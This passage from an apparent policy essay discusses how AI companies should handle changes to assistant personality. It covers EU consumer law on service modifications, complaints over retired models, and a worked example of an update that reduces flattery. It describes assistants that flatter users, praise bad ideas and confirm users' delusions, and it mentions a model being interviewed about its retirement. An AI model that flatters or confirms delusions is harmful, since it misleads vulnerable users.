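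The staff costs need not be enormous. Fortune estimates that OpenAI's 0.1 per cent could mean about 100,000 daily users of GPT-4o. If one in ten complained and each complaint took ten minutes, handling them would take about 1,700 hours, or a little under a year for one full-time employee. Deciding how much weight to give the complaints is harder. A few accounts wrote many of the #keep4o posts, so a company that only counted messages would mostly be measuring persistence.

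### Could European consumer law cover a change of personality?

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) comes closest to a duty to announce changes of character. It covers digital services that a company supplies over a period of time, such as a subscription. The company may alter the service beyond what is necessary to keep it in line with the contract and the law's quality requirements, but only if

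1. the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it,
2. the consumer pays nothing extra, and
3. the company informs the consumer clearly.

If the change makes the service worse for the consumer in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The consumer does not have this right if the company lets them keep the unaltered service at no extra cost and that service still meets the legal standard.

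The article doesn't mention personality, so a user would have to show that the change in manner had affected their access to or use of the service. This would be easiest to show for a companion app. The rules had applied for a year when Luka removed erotic role-play from its paid subscription, and a subscriber in Germany would have had a good argument that the loss was more than minor.

A ChatGPT subscriber would have a harder time. If the assistant writes code as well as before but makes fewer jokes, a court might well call the change minor, because it would probably give more weight to the purpose of the service than to one person's attachment. Marketing could strengthen the subscriber's case. OpenAI said it had designed GPT-5.1 to be "more enjoyable to talk to", according to Axios, and a company that advertises an assistant's manner can't so easily dismiss that manner as a detail.

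A company that removed dangerous flattery could also argue that the change fell outside Article 19, because an assistant that confirms delusions had never met the required standard and the correction only brought the service up to it.

The right to cancel also does little for a user who wants the old companion back, but companies that keep the old version available are exempt from it, which gives them a reason to offer legacy access. Consumers who cancel may be able to retrieve content they provided or created, free of charge, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Content [EU]*. It is unclear whether this includes the companion's half of the conversation. The Directive aims to fully harmonise the rules on modification, which leaves national governments little room to add stricter ones.

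### Who should decide?

Companies have the best claim to make quick decisions, because they can see the tests and the failures, and families may sue them if a model contributes to a death. But companies also save money when they retire old models and earn money when users stay longer, so they have financial reasons to describe a change as safe or popular.

Users bear the loss when a character changes. In one of the posts that Lai collected, a user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and called this a basic right. Choosing a blunt or playful assistant harms nobody else. But users disagree with one another, and those whose false beliefs the assistant confirms may be the least likely to object.

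Regulators can require companies to do things that users can only request, and can represent children and others who are unlikely to organise a campaign. They also act slowly and make imprecise rules, such as China's broad ban on pandering to users.

The wider public has an interest too, because an assistant can affect people who never use it. If the claims in the lawsuit over Suzanne Adams's death are true, she needed protection regardless of the settings her son chose. Legislatures and courts can represent people in her position, but few people would want them to decide details such as how often an assistant jokes.

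Some people would also consult the model. Anthropic's interviews are a small step in that direction, and Opus 3's answers included the phrase "at peace with my own retirement". But Anthropic trained the model whose opinion it asked for, and could train the next one to welcome retirement more warmly. Parents also shape their children's wishes, but they cannot rewrite a child's preferences before asking about them. The Decoder was sceptical of the newsletter, treating it as another attempt by Anthropic to humanise its models. As long as nobody knows whether a model has interests, the interviews are an easy precaution but a weak reason to overrule a user or delay a safety correction.

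These claims are easier to reconcile if each group decides different things. Users can choose the tone and length of replies, and companies can set limits where a style causes harm. Regulators can require notice of changes and check whether the limits are justified. This division is harder to apply when the tone a user chooses is itself the cause of harm.

### An update that flatters less but feels colder

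Suppose a company with 100 million daily users has an update that makes its assistant flatter people less. The old version praised a bad idea in 60 of 200 test conversations, and the new one does so in 20. The average warmth score has also fallen, from 60 to 52 out of 100.

In the non-urgent case, the bad ideas are dull poems and weak business plans. Nobody is in danger, so the company has time to find out whether it can restore the warmth without the flattery. It could try friendlier phrasing and repeat both tests, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5. If the new version is still colder, the company publishes both results and offers the new version as an option for 60 days before making it the default. It keeps the old version for another 60 days for anyone who asks. In the release note, the company tells users plainly that the assistant will disagree more often and may seem less warm, and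 explains where to complain. If many complaints describe the same loss, such as the end of a running joke, the company has time to correct it before retiring the old version.

In the urgent version, testers find that the old assistant confirms a user's delusion in 60 per cent of the relevant conversations and the new one in 5 per cent. If one user in 100,000 has such a conversation each day, that makes 1,000 conversations a day. Waiting 60 days would mean

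60 × 1,000 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 33,000

additional conversations in which the assistant confirms a delusion. No amount of affection for the old manner justifies that delay. The company should act the same day, with a new system prompt or by routing these conversations to a safer model, and tell users at once what it has done. It should not let anyone revert to the old behaviour in those conversations. But it can leave the assistant's jokes and warmth alone elsewhere while it prepares a better correction, and then give the rest of the update the ordinary notice.

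Some cases are less clear. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help users think through questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer them directly. Willison noted that more caution made sense, but that people who relied on the model for such advice could find it unpleasant to lose it suddenly. A company could explain this change and give a few weeks' notice, but apply it immediately in conversations that show signs of abuse or delusion.

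A company might also call a change urgent to avoid giving notice. To prevent this, an outside reviewer could examine the evidence within 30 days. If the danger turned out to be small, the company would have to restore the old version and start the ordinary 60-day period.
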